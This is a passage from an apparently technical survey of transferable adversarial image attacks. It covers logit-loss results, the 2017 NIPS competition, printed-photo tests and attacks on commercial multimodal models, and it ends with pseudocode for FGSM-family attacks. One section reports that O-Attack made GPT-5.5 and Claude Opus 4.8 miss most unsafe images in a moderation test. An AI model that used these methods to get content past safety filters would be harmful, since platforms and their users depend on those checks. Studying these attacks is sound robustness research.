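The loss's derivative with respect to the target class's logit is −1, however confident the network becomes. The experiments also used 300 steps, whereas earlier studies had typically used 20 or fewer. They combined momentum, DI and the translation-invariant method (TI), and kept ε at 16. Each cell in the table gives the success rate after 20 steps, then after 300.

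| Source and target | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9%, 42.6% | 26.7%, 54.7% | 29.3%, 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3%, 30.4% | 18.8%, 34.4% | 24.0%, 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4%, 4.1% | 2.9%, 5.9% | 3.0%, 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1%, 19.4% | 10.1%, 14.7% | 17.2%, 43.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7%, 0.6% | 0.6%, 0.5% | 3.3%, 11.2% |
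| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.6%, 2.4% | 0.6%, 2.5% | 0.8%, 2.9% |

Liu and colleagues had measured a matching rate of 1% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, while the logit loss reached 62.7% with smaller perturbations. The three losses look fairly similar after 20 steps, and most of the logit loss's advantage appears later.

Stopping an attack early can reverse the ranking of the losses. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with ensembles of related networks, the Poincaré and triplet losses averaged 56.8% after 20 steps and cross-entropy 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy was ahead, with 87.7% against 84.4%. The advantage that Li and colleagues had found came from stopping the attack before it converged. The logit loss averaged 88.1%, so the losses hardly differed in this test once the attacks had converged. They differed much more when the ensemble had no architecture in common with the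 target, and the logit loss did best there.

Momentum alone would not have produced strong targeted transfer even with more steps. Zhao and colleagues found that adding only momentum or only TI to the iterative attack made little difference to targeted transfer, while adding only DI helped substantially. They argue that momentum steadies the direction of the steps but doesn't point them any better towards the target class. Diverse inputs change the gradient at every step, so a long attack has to find a perturbation that works for many versions of the image. In untargeted transfer, by contrast, momentum helps by itself and ten steps are usually enough.

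The vanishing gradient may not be the main reason that the logit loss works. For target class t, the input gradient of cross-entropy is

−(1 − pₜ)·∇zₜ + the sum over other classes j of pⱼ·∇zⱼ

Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − pₜ gives −∇zₜ plus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients. If the target has a probability of 0.99 and two other classes have 0.008 and 0.002, those two classes get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Normalisation removes the difference in size between the cross-entropy and logit-loss gradients, but they still differ in direction because cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the target's strongest competitors, which the logit loss doesn't do.

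Another result supports this explanation. Carlini and Wagner's loss also uses logits, but it compares the target class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. It did consistently worse than the plain logit loss, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes hinders transfer. The classes with the highest logits on the source network may well differ from those on the target network.

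Success also depends on the target class. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by their probability on the clean image. The success rate fell from 89.9% for the second-ranked class to 25.1% for the last with cross-entropy, and from 83.8% to 52.8% with the logit loss. A test that used only second-ranked targets would have made cross-entropy look like the better loss.

When they removed the budget, the perturbations began to resemble the target class. They also made a single perturbation for each class, starting from a plain grey image with ε = 16, and added it to 1,000 photographs. When tested on the same network used to make it, the logit version produced the target class 65.9% of the time for VGG-16 and 22.8% for ResNet-50, but only 4.7% for Inception v3. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on meaningful features that many networks learn, which would explain why a perturbation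 that merely confuses one network doesn't produce the same label on another.

The logit attack is also competitive with TTP, which needs much more preparation because it trains an image generator for each target class on additional data. With ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 16, TTP succeeded on 79.6% of images against DenseNet-121, and the logit attack on 75.9%. At ε = 8, the logit attack did better, with 44.5% to TTP's 37.5%. With four ResNets as sources, the logit attack did better at both values of ε, with 92.6% to TTP's 63.2% at ε = 8.

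### Recent attacks on convolutional networks and transformers

Most later attacks keep the many small steps and make the source network harder to satisfy. Clean feature mixup (CFM) blends the internal features of the altered image with those of unrelated clean images. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, add a second disturbance that the attack learns as it runs:

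minimise over the image, maximise over Δz: loss(image, target class), with Δz added to the network's features

The image therefore has to keep its target label under the worst-case change to its features. Solving the inner problem fully at each step would be slow, so Liang and colleagues carry Δz over from the previous step and update it in a few randomly chosen layers, using the same forward and backward pass that updates the image. The rest of the attack is MI-FGSM with the logit loss. They report higher success than CFM with little computation.

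An attacker can also improve finished examples by fine-tuning them on the source network's internal features. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) averages the examples produced during fine-tuning. For cross-entropy attacks from ResNet-50, this raised the success rate from 30.5% to 60.2% on VGG-16 and from 3.9% to 13.6% on Inception v3. Stronger attacks gained less. The starting rates for the cross-entropy attacks closely replicate those of Zhao and colleagues.

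In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps at ε = 16. The table averages their results over three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, leaving out ResNet-50, their usual source model. ODI renders the image on random 3D objects, Everywhere works on many small regions of the image at once, and M3D trains a generator. L2T learns which image transformations to apply. It is an untargeted method that Wang and colleagues adapted for targeted attacks.

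| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | ViT only | Visformer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré and triplet | 6.7% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 13.9% |
| Logit | 19.6% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| ODI | 24.7% | 19.8% | 5.4% | 40.2% |
| CFM | 54.7% | 42.4% | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Everywhere | 60.5% | 49.1% | 23.0% | 72.6% |
| M3D | 76.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 76.4% |
| L2T | 82.8% | 73.7% | 41.5% | 93.6% |

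The best attacks now reach a chosen class on most images, even when averaged over transformers, but success varies widely from one transformer to another. Attacks made on ResNet-50 transferred much better to Visformer, which combines attention with convolutions, than to ViT, which relies almost entirely on attention. Transfer still depends heavily on how similar the source and target models are, as it did for the ResNets in 2016.

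L2T matched or beat Everywhere on every ordinary network and every defence in Wang and colleagues' results, although they call Everywhere the state of the art among input transformations. They also say attacks on internal features consistently transfer better than attacks on logits. CFM's results support this, but FFT, another feature-based attack, averaged only 10.7% on the convolutional networks, about half the rate of the logit attack. The benchmark doesn't equalise the number of gradients each attack computes, so part of L2T's lead may come from extra computation.

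The absolute rates are hard to compare with older ones. The logit attack succeeded on 22.8% of the images on VGG-16, where Zhao and colleagues had measured 62.7%. On ResNet-50, the source network, it succeeded on only 57.2%, even with full access to the weights. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation. If they used these weights for the source, that might explain some of the gap. But other attacks reached nearly 100% on the same network, so the logit attack's settings may also have lowered its rates.

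Most defences still stop nearly all of these attacks. None of the seven in the table had a success rate above 3.5% against adversarial training, randomised smoothing or two methods that purify the image before classifying it. These low rates are more informative than untargeted success rates, because a defended network's ordinary mistakes rarely match the attacker's target. The exception was HGD, which removes noise with a trained network but leaves the classifier unchanged. L2T produced the chosen class on 86.8% of the images HGD defended.

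## The 2017 competition, printed photographs and deployed systems

In most of the transfer experiments above, an attack's designers also chose the networks they tested it on. In 2017, Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, where entrants could not choose because every attack ran against every defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

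### How the competition worked

The competition had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes but had never appeared in a public dataset. Teams could develop their programs on 1,000 similar images and try them out in three optional rounds, but they could not query the defences they would face.

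The organisers split the photographs into batches of 100 and gave each batch a budget of ε = 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random. An attack had 500 seconds per batch, and the organisers clipped any change that exceeded the budget. They then scored each program as follows:

attack score = image–defence pairs on which the attack succeeds / all image–defence pairs

defence score = image–attack pairs that the defence classifies correctly / all image–attack pairs

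The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Programs that crashed or ran out of time did not count towards the other side's scores. The published totals imply that 105 defences and 145 attacks counted, so each attack's score is based on 525,000 classifications.

Afterwards, the organisers also computed worst-case scores. An attack's worst-case score is its lowest success rate against any defence, and a defence's is its lowest accuracy under any attack.

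| Track | Entry | Rank | Score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | TSAIL | 1 | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack | Sangxia | 2 | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Untargeted attack | FGSM (organisers' baseline) | 44 | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| Targeted attack | TSAIL | 1 | 40.2% | 0% |
| Targeted attack | Sangxia | 2 | 36.9% | 0% |
| Targeted attack | Iterative target class, 20 steps (baseline) | 24 | 20.0% | 0% |
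| Defence | TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence | iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Defence | Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Defence | Ensemble adversarial training (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

### The winning attacks

TSAIL, a Tsinghua University team that included Dong, won both attack tracks with momentum methods. Its untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps, with a decay factor of 1, on a weighted average of the logits of eight networks. Four of the networks were trained normally, three had ensemble adversarial training, and one was Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3, which was weighted a quarter as much as each of the others. Dong and colleagues list ResNet-152 among the normally trained networks, while the competition report lists ResNet-101 instead.

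The entry scored more than twice as high as the FGSM baseline, but this is weak evidence about momentum itself, because the entry also used eight source networks. It beat Sangxia's second-placed attack by only half a percentage point. Sangxia's attack had a much better worst case, so an attacker facing a single unknown defence might well have preferred it.

The targeted entry was not quite the method in Dong and colleagues' paper. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, and replaced the sign with rounding:

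gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y_target)/std(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y_target))

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α·clip(round(gₜ₊₁), −2, 2)

For example, if three pixels have entries of 0.3, 0.8 and −3.6 in the running sum, the first stays unchanged, the second changes by one step and the third changes by two steps in the opposite direction. The sign function would have changed all three by one step.

The team used two configurations. For ε = 4, the attack took 40 steps on two networks: Inception v3, with a weight of 1/3, and the Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, with a weight of 2/3. For larger budgets, it took 20 steps on five networks. Those two had weights of 4/11 each, and three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 had 1/11 each. (Dong and colleagues print only four weights for the five networks.)

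TSAIL found no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it designed its entry to attack commonly used networks whose weights it had. Its score of 40.2% therefore probably comes mostly from defences built on those networks. Against at least one defence, the entry never produced the chosen class. In effect, the targeted track measured how well attackers guessed which public models defenders would start from.

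This affects the untargeted track too. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winning defence used four pre-trained networks. Two of them had ensemble adversarial training and were also among the winning attack's source models. The rules called for attacks on unknown classifiers, but attackers could make a good guess at many of them. A real attacker could make the same guess about a company that fine-tunes a public model, but not about one that trains its own from scratch.

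### How the defences fared

TSAIL also won the defence track. Its defence, HGD, passes each image through a network trained to predict the adversarial perturbation, subtracts the prediction and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. A denoiser that merely matches the clean pixels can leave small errors that grow as they pass through the classifier. HGD therefore learns to minimise

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

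where x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised one and f gives the classifier's features in its last convolutional layer. The team trained one denoiser for each of the four networks, on 14 kinds of attack at ε = 16, and averaged the networks' logits.

HGD's average accuracy was 95.3%, but one attack cut it to 11.8%. This barely affected the average because there were 145 attacks, so one that fools a defence on 88% of the images lowers its score by only 0.6 points. A real attacker would use the attack that works, so worst-case accuracy is more relevant. By that measure the best defence was the one in 24th place, and even it misclassified 46% of the images under its worst attack.

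The organisers' baseline was the Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues, who trained it, report that it classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy averaged 77.3% over all the attacks but fell to 1.9% in the worst case. Its weights were public, so some teams probably used them to attack it directly, and ensemble adversarial training offers little protection against that.

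Even the worst-case scores may overstate the defences' robustness, because no team could design an attack for a particular rival's defence, as an attacker with a single target would. Kurakin and colleagues note that denoising defences fail when the attacker knows about them and has the model's weights.

### Photographing printed examples

The competition gave classifiers the altered pixel values directly. An attacker who puts up a sign or a poster has no such control, because the camera decides which pixels reach the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues had tested this in 2016 with an office printer and a phone, using examples made with full access to Inception v3:

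1. They printed clean and altered versions of the images, several pairs to a page, with square barcodes in the corners.
2. They photographed each page by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, roughly straight on and in normal indoor light.
3. A program used the barcodes to straighten the photograph and cut out the images.
4. Inception v3 classified the results.

They summarised the outcome as a destruction rate, which is the share of successfully altered images that the network classifies correctly again once they have been printed and photographed. An alteration is successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly. If an attack fools the network on 80 images and photographing the prints restores the right answer on 20 of them, the rate is 25%.

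Each condition used 102 images. In one set of tests, the researchers picked them at random. In the prefiltered tests, they kept only images for which the attack had already worked on the digital version, with the network at least 80% confident in a wrong class. The table gives top-1 destruction rates.

| Attack | Prefiltered, ε = 2 | Prefiltered, ε = 4 | Prefiltered, ε = 8 | Prefiltered, ε = 16 | Random images, ε = 16 |
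|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| I-FGSM | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least likely class | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% | 72.2% |

The ranking is the reverse of the one for digital images. On the random images at ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack left the network with 1.0% accuracy before printing and 60.0% after. FGSM left it with 36.3% before and 36.4% after, so printing and photographing did not weaken FGSM overall.

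Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that iterative attacks make subtler changes, which are easier to destroy. Unlike FGSM, an iterative attack keeps adjusting pixels to suit the network's response to one exact image. Many of these fine adjustments disappear when the image is printed and photographed, because the process blurs neighbouring pixels together and adds noise.

Tests with simulated changes to 1,000 images support this. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which damage fine detail, destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative examples.

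Prefiltering helped the attacker with FGSM, as expected, but it raised I-FGSM's destruction rate at ε = 16 from 40.4% to 60.0%. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks reach very high confidence through especially delicate combinations of changes, so selecting for confidence would select the most fragile examples.

FGSM's advantage may also come from size, because its perturbations have a much larger L2 norm than I-FGSM's within the same budget. Kurakin and colleagues did not compare perturbations of equal L2 norm, so their experiment can't separate the effect of fineness from that of size. The experiment also predates the momentum method, whose perturbations are larger than I-FGSM's and might have survived better.

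### How far the photograph results go

The samples are small but large enough to rank the attacks. The percentages imply that about 99 FGSM images, 90 I-FGSM images and 96 least-likely-class images remained at ε = 16 after the researchers discarded photographs with unreadable barcodes. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore about 2% to 11% for FGSM, 50% to 70% for I-FGSM and 79% to 93% for the least-likely-class method. Results for neighbouring values of ε are much harder to tell apart.

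The true uncertainty is larger because the images aren't independent. Each page held several images, so one blurred photograph could affect them all. The lighting, angle and distance also varied from page to page. The researchers left these uncontrolled on purpose, to see whether the attacks would survive ordinary handling, so part of the difference between two conditions may come from how the pages were photographed.

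The error rates on clean photographs give some idea of how large this effect was. In the prefiltered tests at ε = 16, the network misclassified 18.2% of the clean photographs and 94.9% of the altered ones in the FGSM condition, 6.7% and 40.0% in the I-FGSM condition, and 4.2% and 12.5% in the least-likely-class condition. FGSM's examples clearly survived being photographed. The least-likely-class attack raised the error rate by only about eight percentage points, and at ε = 2 the network did slightly better on that attack's altered photographs than on the clean ones.

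The experiment therefore shows that a physical attack can work even if the attacker doesn't account for the camera. Kurakin and colleagues treat their success rates as a lower bound, since an attacker could model the printing and photographing while making the example. But a flat page photographed from straight ahead is an easy case, and the attacker had the network's weights. The only physical test on a different model was a demonstration in which a phone app recognised a clean printed picture of a washing machine and mislabelled the altered ones.

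### The Clarifai test

Also in 2016, Liu and colleagues tested their ImageNet examples on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its model or training data. They submitted 100 original photographs, 200 untargeted examples and 200 targeted ones. They generated half of the examples on VGG-16 alone and half on an ensemble of four networks, all with the slow optimisation attack rather than FGSM.

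Most of the untargeted examples fooled the service, though the paper gives no exact rate. The results for the targeted examples were:

| Made on | Labels unrelated to the true class | Labels close to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four networks | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so an exact match was impossible and the researchers judged for themselves whether its answers were close to the target, which is a matter of opinion. For an image of a dog sled altered so that a classifier would label it a rose hip, the service returned "cherry", "branch", "fruit", "food" and "season".

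The perturbations were also large, and Liu and colleagues did not send Clarifai any images with random noise of the same size, so poor image quality may have caused some of the unrelated labels. Noise can't easily explain the 18%, however, because it wouldn't be expected to favour the chosen class. The 18% is therefore more convincing evidence that an attack can transfer to a system whose design the attacker doesn't know.

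### From labelling services to multimodal models

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested MI-FGSM and its successors on four Chinese cloud labelling services and five multimodal models, which are language models that also take images and answer questions about them in text. The multimodal models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Gemini Pro, a Gemini Flash and a Claude Sonnet. To attack these models, they made adversarial examples on ResNet-50, Inception v3 and a vision transformer together. Their own attack, GGS, averages gradients at 20 nearby points per step, using the gradient at the previous point to help choose the next. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack.

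| Attack | Four labelling services, average | GPT-4o | Five multimodal models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 31.1% | 77.0% | 74.7% |
| NI-FGSM | 35.7% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 32.2% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| PGN | 22.0% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| GGS | 15.6% | 43.1% | 47.5% |

MI-FGSM roughly halved the labelling services' accuracy and had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Its apparent advantage over two of its successors on the labelling services depends on a single odd result. Huawei's service had 25.0% accuracy under MI-FGSM, compared with 49.8% under NI-FGSM and 47.0% under VMI-FGSM. If its accuracy under MI-FGSM had been near 49%, the average accuracy of the services under that attack would have been about 37%.

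The attacks rank in the same order on multimodal models as in the common-condition benchmarks, with the sampling and flat-region attacks well ahead. The original momentum method had little effect on the multimodal models, but stronger attacks using the same three source networks lowered the models' average accuracy by more than 30 points.

Attacks made on classifiers can look stronger under other test rules. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested momentum attacks made on ResNet-50 against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL, using 100 images. Its best attack averaged 66.0% success on yes-or-no questions that named the true object, and 75.0% when the model had to name the main object. Claude 3.5 also judged the open answers, including its own. Niu and colleagues' models misclassified about a fifth of the clean images, and if the models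 here did the same, part of each success rate reflects ordinary mistakes.

### Attacks built on image encoders

The more effective attacks on multimodal models use CLIP instead of a classifier. CLIP is a family of public networks trained to represent an image and its caption by similar vectors. The attacker picks a target image and changes the original so that its vector moves towards the target's. The target is thus a whole scene rather than a class label.

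In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary I-FGSM steps on three CLIP models, using images from the 2017 competition. Their M-Attack compares a different random crop of the altered image at every step. They report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and also tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

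The crops seem to help M-Attack transfer, as diverse inputs do for attacks on classifiers. When Li and colleagues compared whole images instead, the altered image's vector came closest to the target's on the source models, but the attack transferred worst, another case in which a better optimum on the source did not improve transfer.

Newer models resist this attack better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran it with the same three CLIP models and compared it with their own O-Attack. O-Attack uses several late layers of each model and takes its steps with Adam instead of the sign function. The table gives success rates.

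| Model | M-Attack, ε = 8 | M-Attack, ε = 16 | O-Attack, ε = 8 | O-Attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.0% | 29.1% | 52.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 4.0% | 42.8% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 21.0% | 38.2% | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 85.7% |

M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from over 90% to 29.1%, but O-Attack recovered most of the loss within about a year and a half with the same source models and budget, so the fall may not reflect a large gain in robustness. Some of it may also come from differences in scoring. Nie and colleagues had each model describe both the altered image and the target image, and counted a success when a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions above 0.5. This judge doesn't seem too lenient, since two older attacks averaged only 0.6% and 2.1% over the ten commercial models.

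*On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) also found newer OpenAI models harder to fool. It altered images together with their captions, then asked small models whether each pair matched. SGA, an existing attack, succeeded on 69.0% of the pairs with GPT-4.1 nano and 68.6% with GPT-4.1 mini, but on 32.9% with GPT-5 nano and 47.4% with GPT-5 mini.

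Simple transfer from one public encoder is no longer a strong test of commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found this method less effective on them, so its reported results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 include only attacks that combine several source models with diverse inputs.

Most of these tests measure success rates on large batches of images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) adds individual examples that its researchers uploaded through the chatbots' ordinary web pages. In one example, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. Selected examples can't establish a success rate, but they show that an attack can still work after whatever processing the web pages apply to an uploaded image.

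The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer generations by December 2026. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that old attacks will do worse on these newer models, but they are a poor guide to how new attacks will do.

### A test closer to misuse

Nie and colleagues also tested a case in which an attacker might have a motive. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 detected the content in 76.3% of the unaltered unsafe images, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 65.7%. After O-Attack, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%.

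More reasoning did not reliably defend against O-Attack. In a separate test of image descriptions, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. The attack needs little compute, taking about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card.

These are large effects on recent models, and the attacker made the images without the models' weights or any queries to them. But the test used a general-purpose model as the moderator. A platform might also use dedicated classifiers, lists of known images, user reports and human reviewers, which the test did not measure. It also doesn't show that anyone outside a laboratory uses such attacks. Someone who wants to get an unsafe picture past a filter may find it easier to crop it, cover part of it or upload it somewhere else.

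## Software libraries and the repeatability of attacks

The one-line formula for FGSM leaves several decisions to the programmer, including the pixel scale, the label and whether to clip the result. Two implementations can therefore give different accuracies for the same network. Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *cleverhans v1.0.0*, gave this as their reason for publishing a shared library. Without a standard implementation, readers can't tell whether a network scored well because it is robust or because the attack code was weak.

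### The main libraries

CleverHans came from OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University. Version 1.0.0 contained only FGSM and an attack that changes a few chosen pixels. By version 2.1.0, in 2018, the library also had the L-BFGS attack, I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM.

In CleverHans, the user chooses FGSM's step size. In early versions of Foolbox, which the Bethge lab at the University of Tübingen released in 2017, attacks instead tuned their own settings to find the smallest perturbation that worked. FGSM's success rate therefore measured something different in the two libraries.

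IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. ART also covers poisoned training data, stolen models and attacks on the privacy of training data.

Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) introduced AdverTorch in *advertorch v0.1*. They built it at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute. According to RBC Borealis, Foolbox attacked images one at a time at that point, which made it too slow for anything except evaluation. Adversarial training needs a new batch of adversarial examples at every update.

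Torchattacks (Kim, 2020) is a collection of attacks for PyTorch. TransferAttack is the code for Wang, Ge and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks. RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) ranks defended models using AutoAttack and includes the models' weights.

| Library | Makers and date | Attacks include | Frameworks | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University, 2016 | L-BFGS, FGSM, FGM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM (version 2.1.0) | First TensorFlow, later also PyTorch and JAX | Unclear |
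| Foolbox | Bethge lab, 2017 | FGSM, FGM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM; early versions also L-BFGS and raw gradient | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Last release March 2024 |
| ART | IBM, 2018 | FGSM, FGM, I-FGSM, PGD, APGD | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and others | Release in July 2025, code changes until December 2025 |
| AdverTorch | Borealis AI, 2019 | FGSM, PGD | PyTorch | Last change September 2023 |
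| Torchattacks | Kim, 2020 | FGSM, PGD, APGD | PyTorch | Unclear |
| TransferAttack | Wang, Ge and colleagues | FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and its successors | PyTorch | Benchmark published in 2026 |
| RobustBench | Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021 | AutoAttack | PyTorch | Researchers still use it in 2026 |

ART seems to be the best maintained of the general libraries, though even its development has slowed. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025. When OpenTrain checked the repository in June 2026 for *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, nobody had updated it for 180 days. The newest Foolbox release on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, is 3.3.4 from March 2024. It added MI-FGSM to the rewritten version 3 of the library. AdverTorch last changed in September 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects.

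An unmaintained library can still reproduce old results if it runs. AdverTorch's developers wrote it for Python 3.6 and PyTorch 0.4.1 and 1.0.0, so someone repeating an experiment from 2019 may have to install software from that time.

### What makes a result repeatable

All the general libraries put a wrapper around the model, so that the attack code can get outputs and gradients without depending on the model's internals. The wrapper is also a good place for preprocessing. Some networks take their colour channels in the order red, green, blue and others in the reverse order, and PyUp's copy of Foolbox's release notes describes a wrapper option that swaps them. If users had to write this step themselves, some would get it wrong and attack a network that was already receiving incorrect inputs.

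A wrapper can also declare the lowest and highest valid pixel values. According to the change log kept by Safety, a service that tracks Python packages, Foolbox 3.3.3 began checking that every input lies within the model's declared bounds. The earlier version 0.4 had started measuring distances relative to those bounds, so a distance of 0.1 means the same whether a model takes pixels from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1.

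Batching makes large tests practical because the computer calculates the gradients for many images at once. Foolbox gained batch support in version 2.0, and its developers rewrote every attack around batches for version 3. An image's result should not depend on the other images in its batch, but in PyTorch it can if the user leaves the model in training mode, where batch normalisation uses the batch's own averages. Dropout also switches off units at random in this mode. Foolbox 2.3.0 therefore warns the user whenever the model is in training mode, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*.

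Random seeds matter only for attacks that make random choices. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM start from the clean image and take the same steps each time on a given model, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. PGD in later versions of CleverHans starts from a random point by default. Fixing the seed makes such a run repeatable only if the batches and their order also stay the same, since otherwise each image gets different noise.

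Papernot and colleagues also said that researchers should report the library's version number, the attack and all its settings, and their preprocessing. Under their rules, any bug fix that changes a benchmark result should raise the major version number, for example from 1 to 2. They wrote that nobody had yet found a bug affecting a published benchmark, but the version notes in the same report list two fixes that do affect benchmarks. One bug had weakened both training and the construction of adversarial examples, and the other could make accuracy look too high. Papernot and colleagues advised users to replace every benchmark made with version 0.1.

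None of this helps if two laboratories attack different networks with the same name. RobustBench addresses this problem by sharing the networks' weights. Cinà and colleagues store a SHA-512 hash of each test image in their AttackBench results. The hash is a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes, so other researchers can check that they have the same images without anyone redistributing a copyrighted dataset.

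### One routine for three attacks

FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM differ so little that a single routine can run all of them:

```
attack(model, x, label, ε, T, α, μ, targeted, random_start, low, high):
    x_adv ← x
    if random_start:
        x_adv ← clip(x + uniform noise between −ε and ε, low, high)
    m ← 0
    direction ← −1 if targeted, otherwise +1

    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of loss(model(x_adv), label) with respect to x_adv
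        g ← g / max(sum of |g|, tiny)        (separately for each image)
        m ← μ·m + g
        x_adv ← x_adv + direction·α·sign(m)
        x_adv ← clip(x_adv, x − ε, x + ε)
        x_adv ← clip(x_adv, low, high)

    return x_adv
```

Here low and high are the limits of the pixel range, and *tiny* prevents division by zero. For a targeted attack, the label is the target class. These settings select the method:

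| Method | Steps T | Step size α | Decay μ | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | ε | 0 | no |
| I-FGSM | 10 | ε/10 | 0 | no |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | ε/10 | 1 | no |
| PGD | 40 | chosen by the user | 0 | yes |

Software libraries can implement related attacks with shared code. In later versions of CleverHans, the *attacks module* treats I-FGSM as a special case of the PGD class. *BlackboxBench* (2023) goes further and lets users assemble a transfer attack from interchangeable blocks, each containing the central idea of one published method.

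### Dividing by the sum or the mean

Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries, while CleverHans 2.1.0 divides by their mean. Under the L∞ norm, both versions take exactly the same steps. Suppose an image has n pixel values and S is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The mean is S/n, so

g/(S/n) = n·(g/S)

Every gradient that enters the running sum is n times as large as in the paper. The running sum starts at zero, so it is also n times as large after every step:

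μ·(n·m) + n·(g/S) = n·(μ·m + g/S)

Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum only multiplies the running sum by a positive number. This doesn't change any signs, and the attack uses only the signs. For example, take μ = 1 and two successive gradients of (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.3). Dividing by the sum gives (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, −0.75), which add up to (0.5, −1). Dividing by the mean gives (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), which add up to (1, −2). Both attacks brighten the first pixel and darken the second. The L2 version isn't affected either, because it divides the running sum by its own length before each step.

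The equivalence fails if an attack uses the size of the running sum, as NI-FGSM does in its look-ahead step. It also fails if the code takes the mean over a whole batch, because the weights of an image's gradients then depend on the other images in the batch. CleverHans computes a separate mean for each image.

In the CleverHans discussion *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, one user objected that CleverHans doesn't normalise the gradient in PGD, whereas another library does. Normalisation makes no difference to an L∞ attack without momentum, but it would matter for an attack that follows the gradient itself rather than its sign.

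### Settings that change the result

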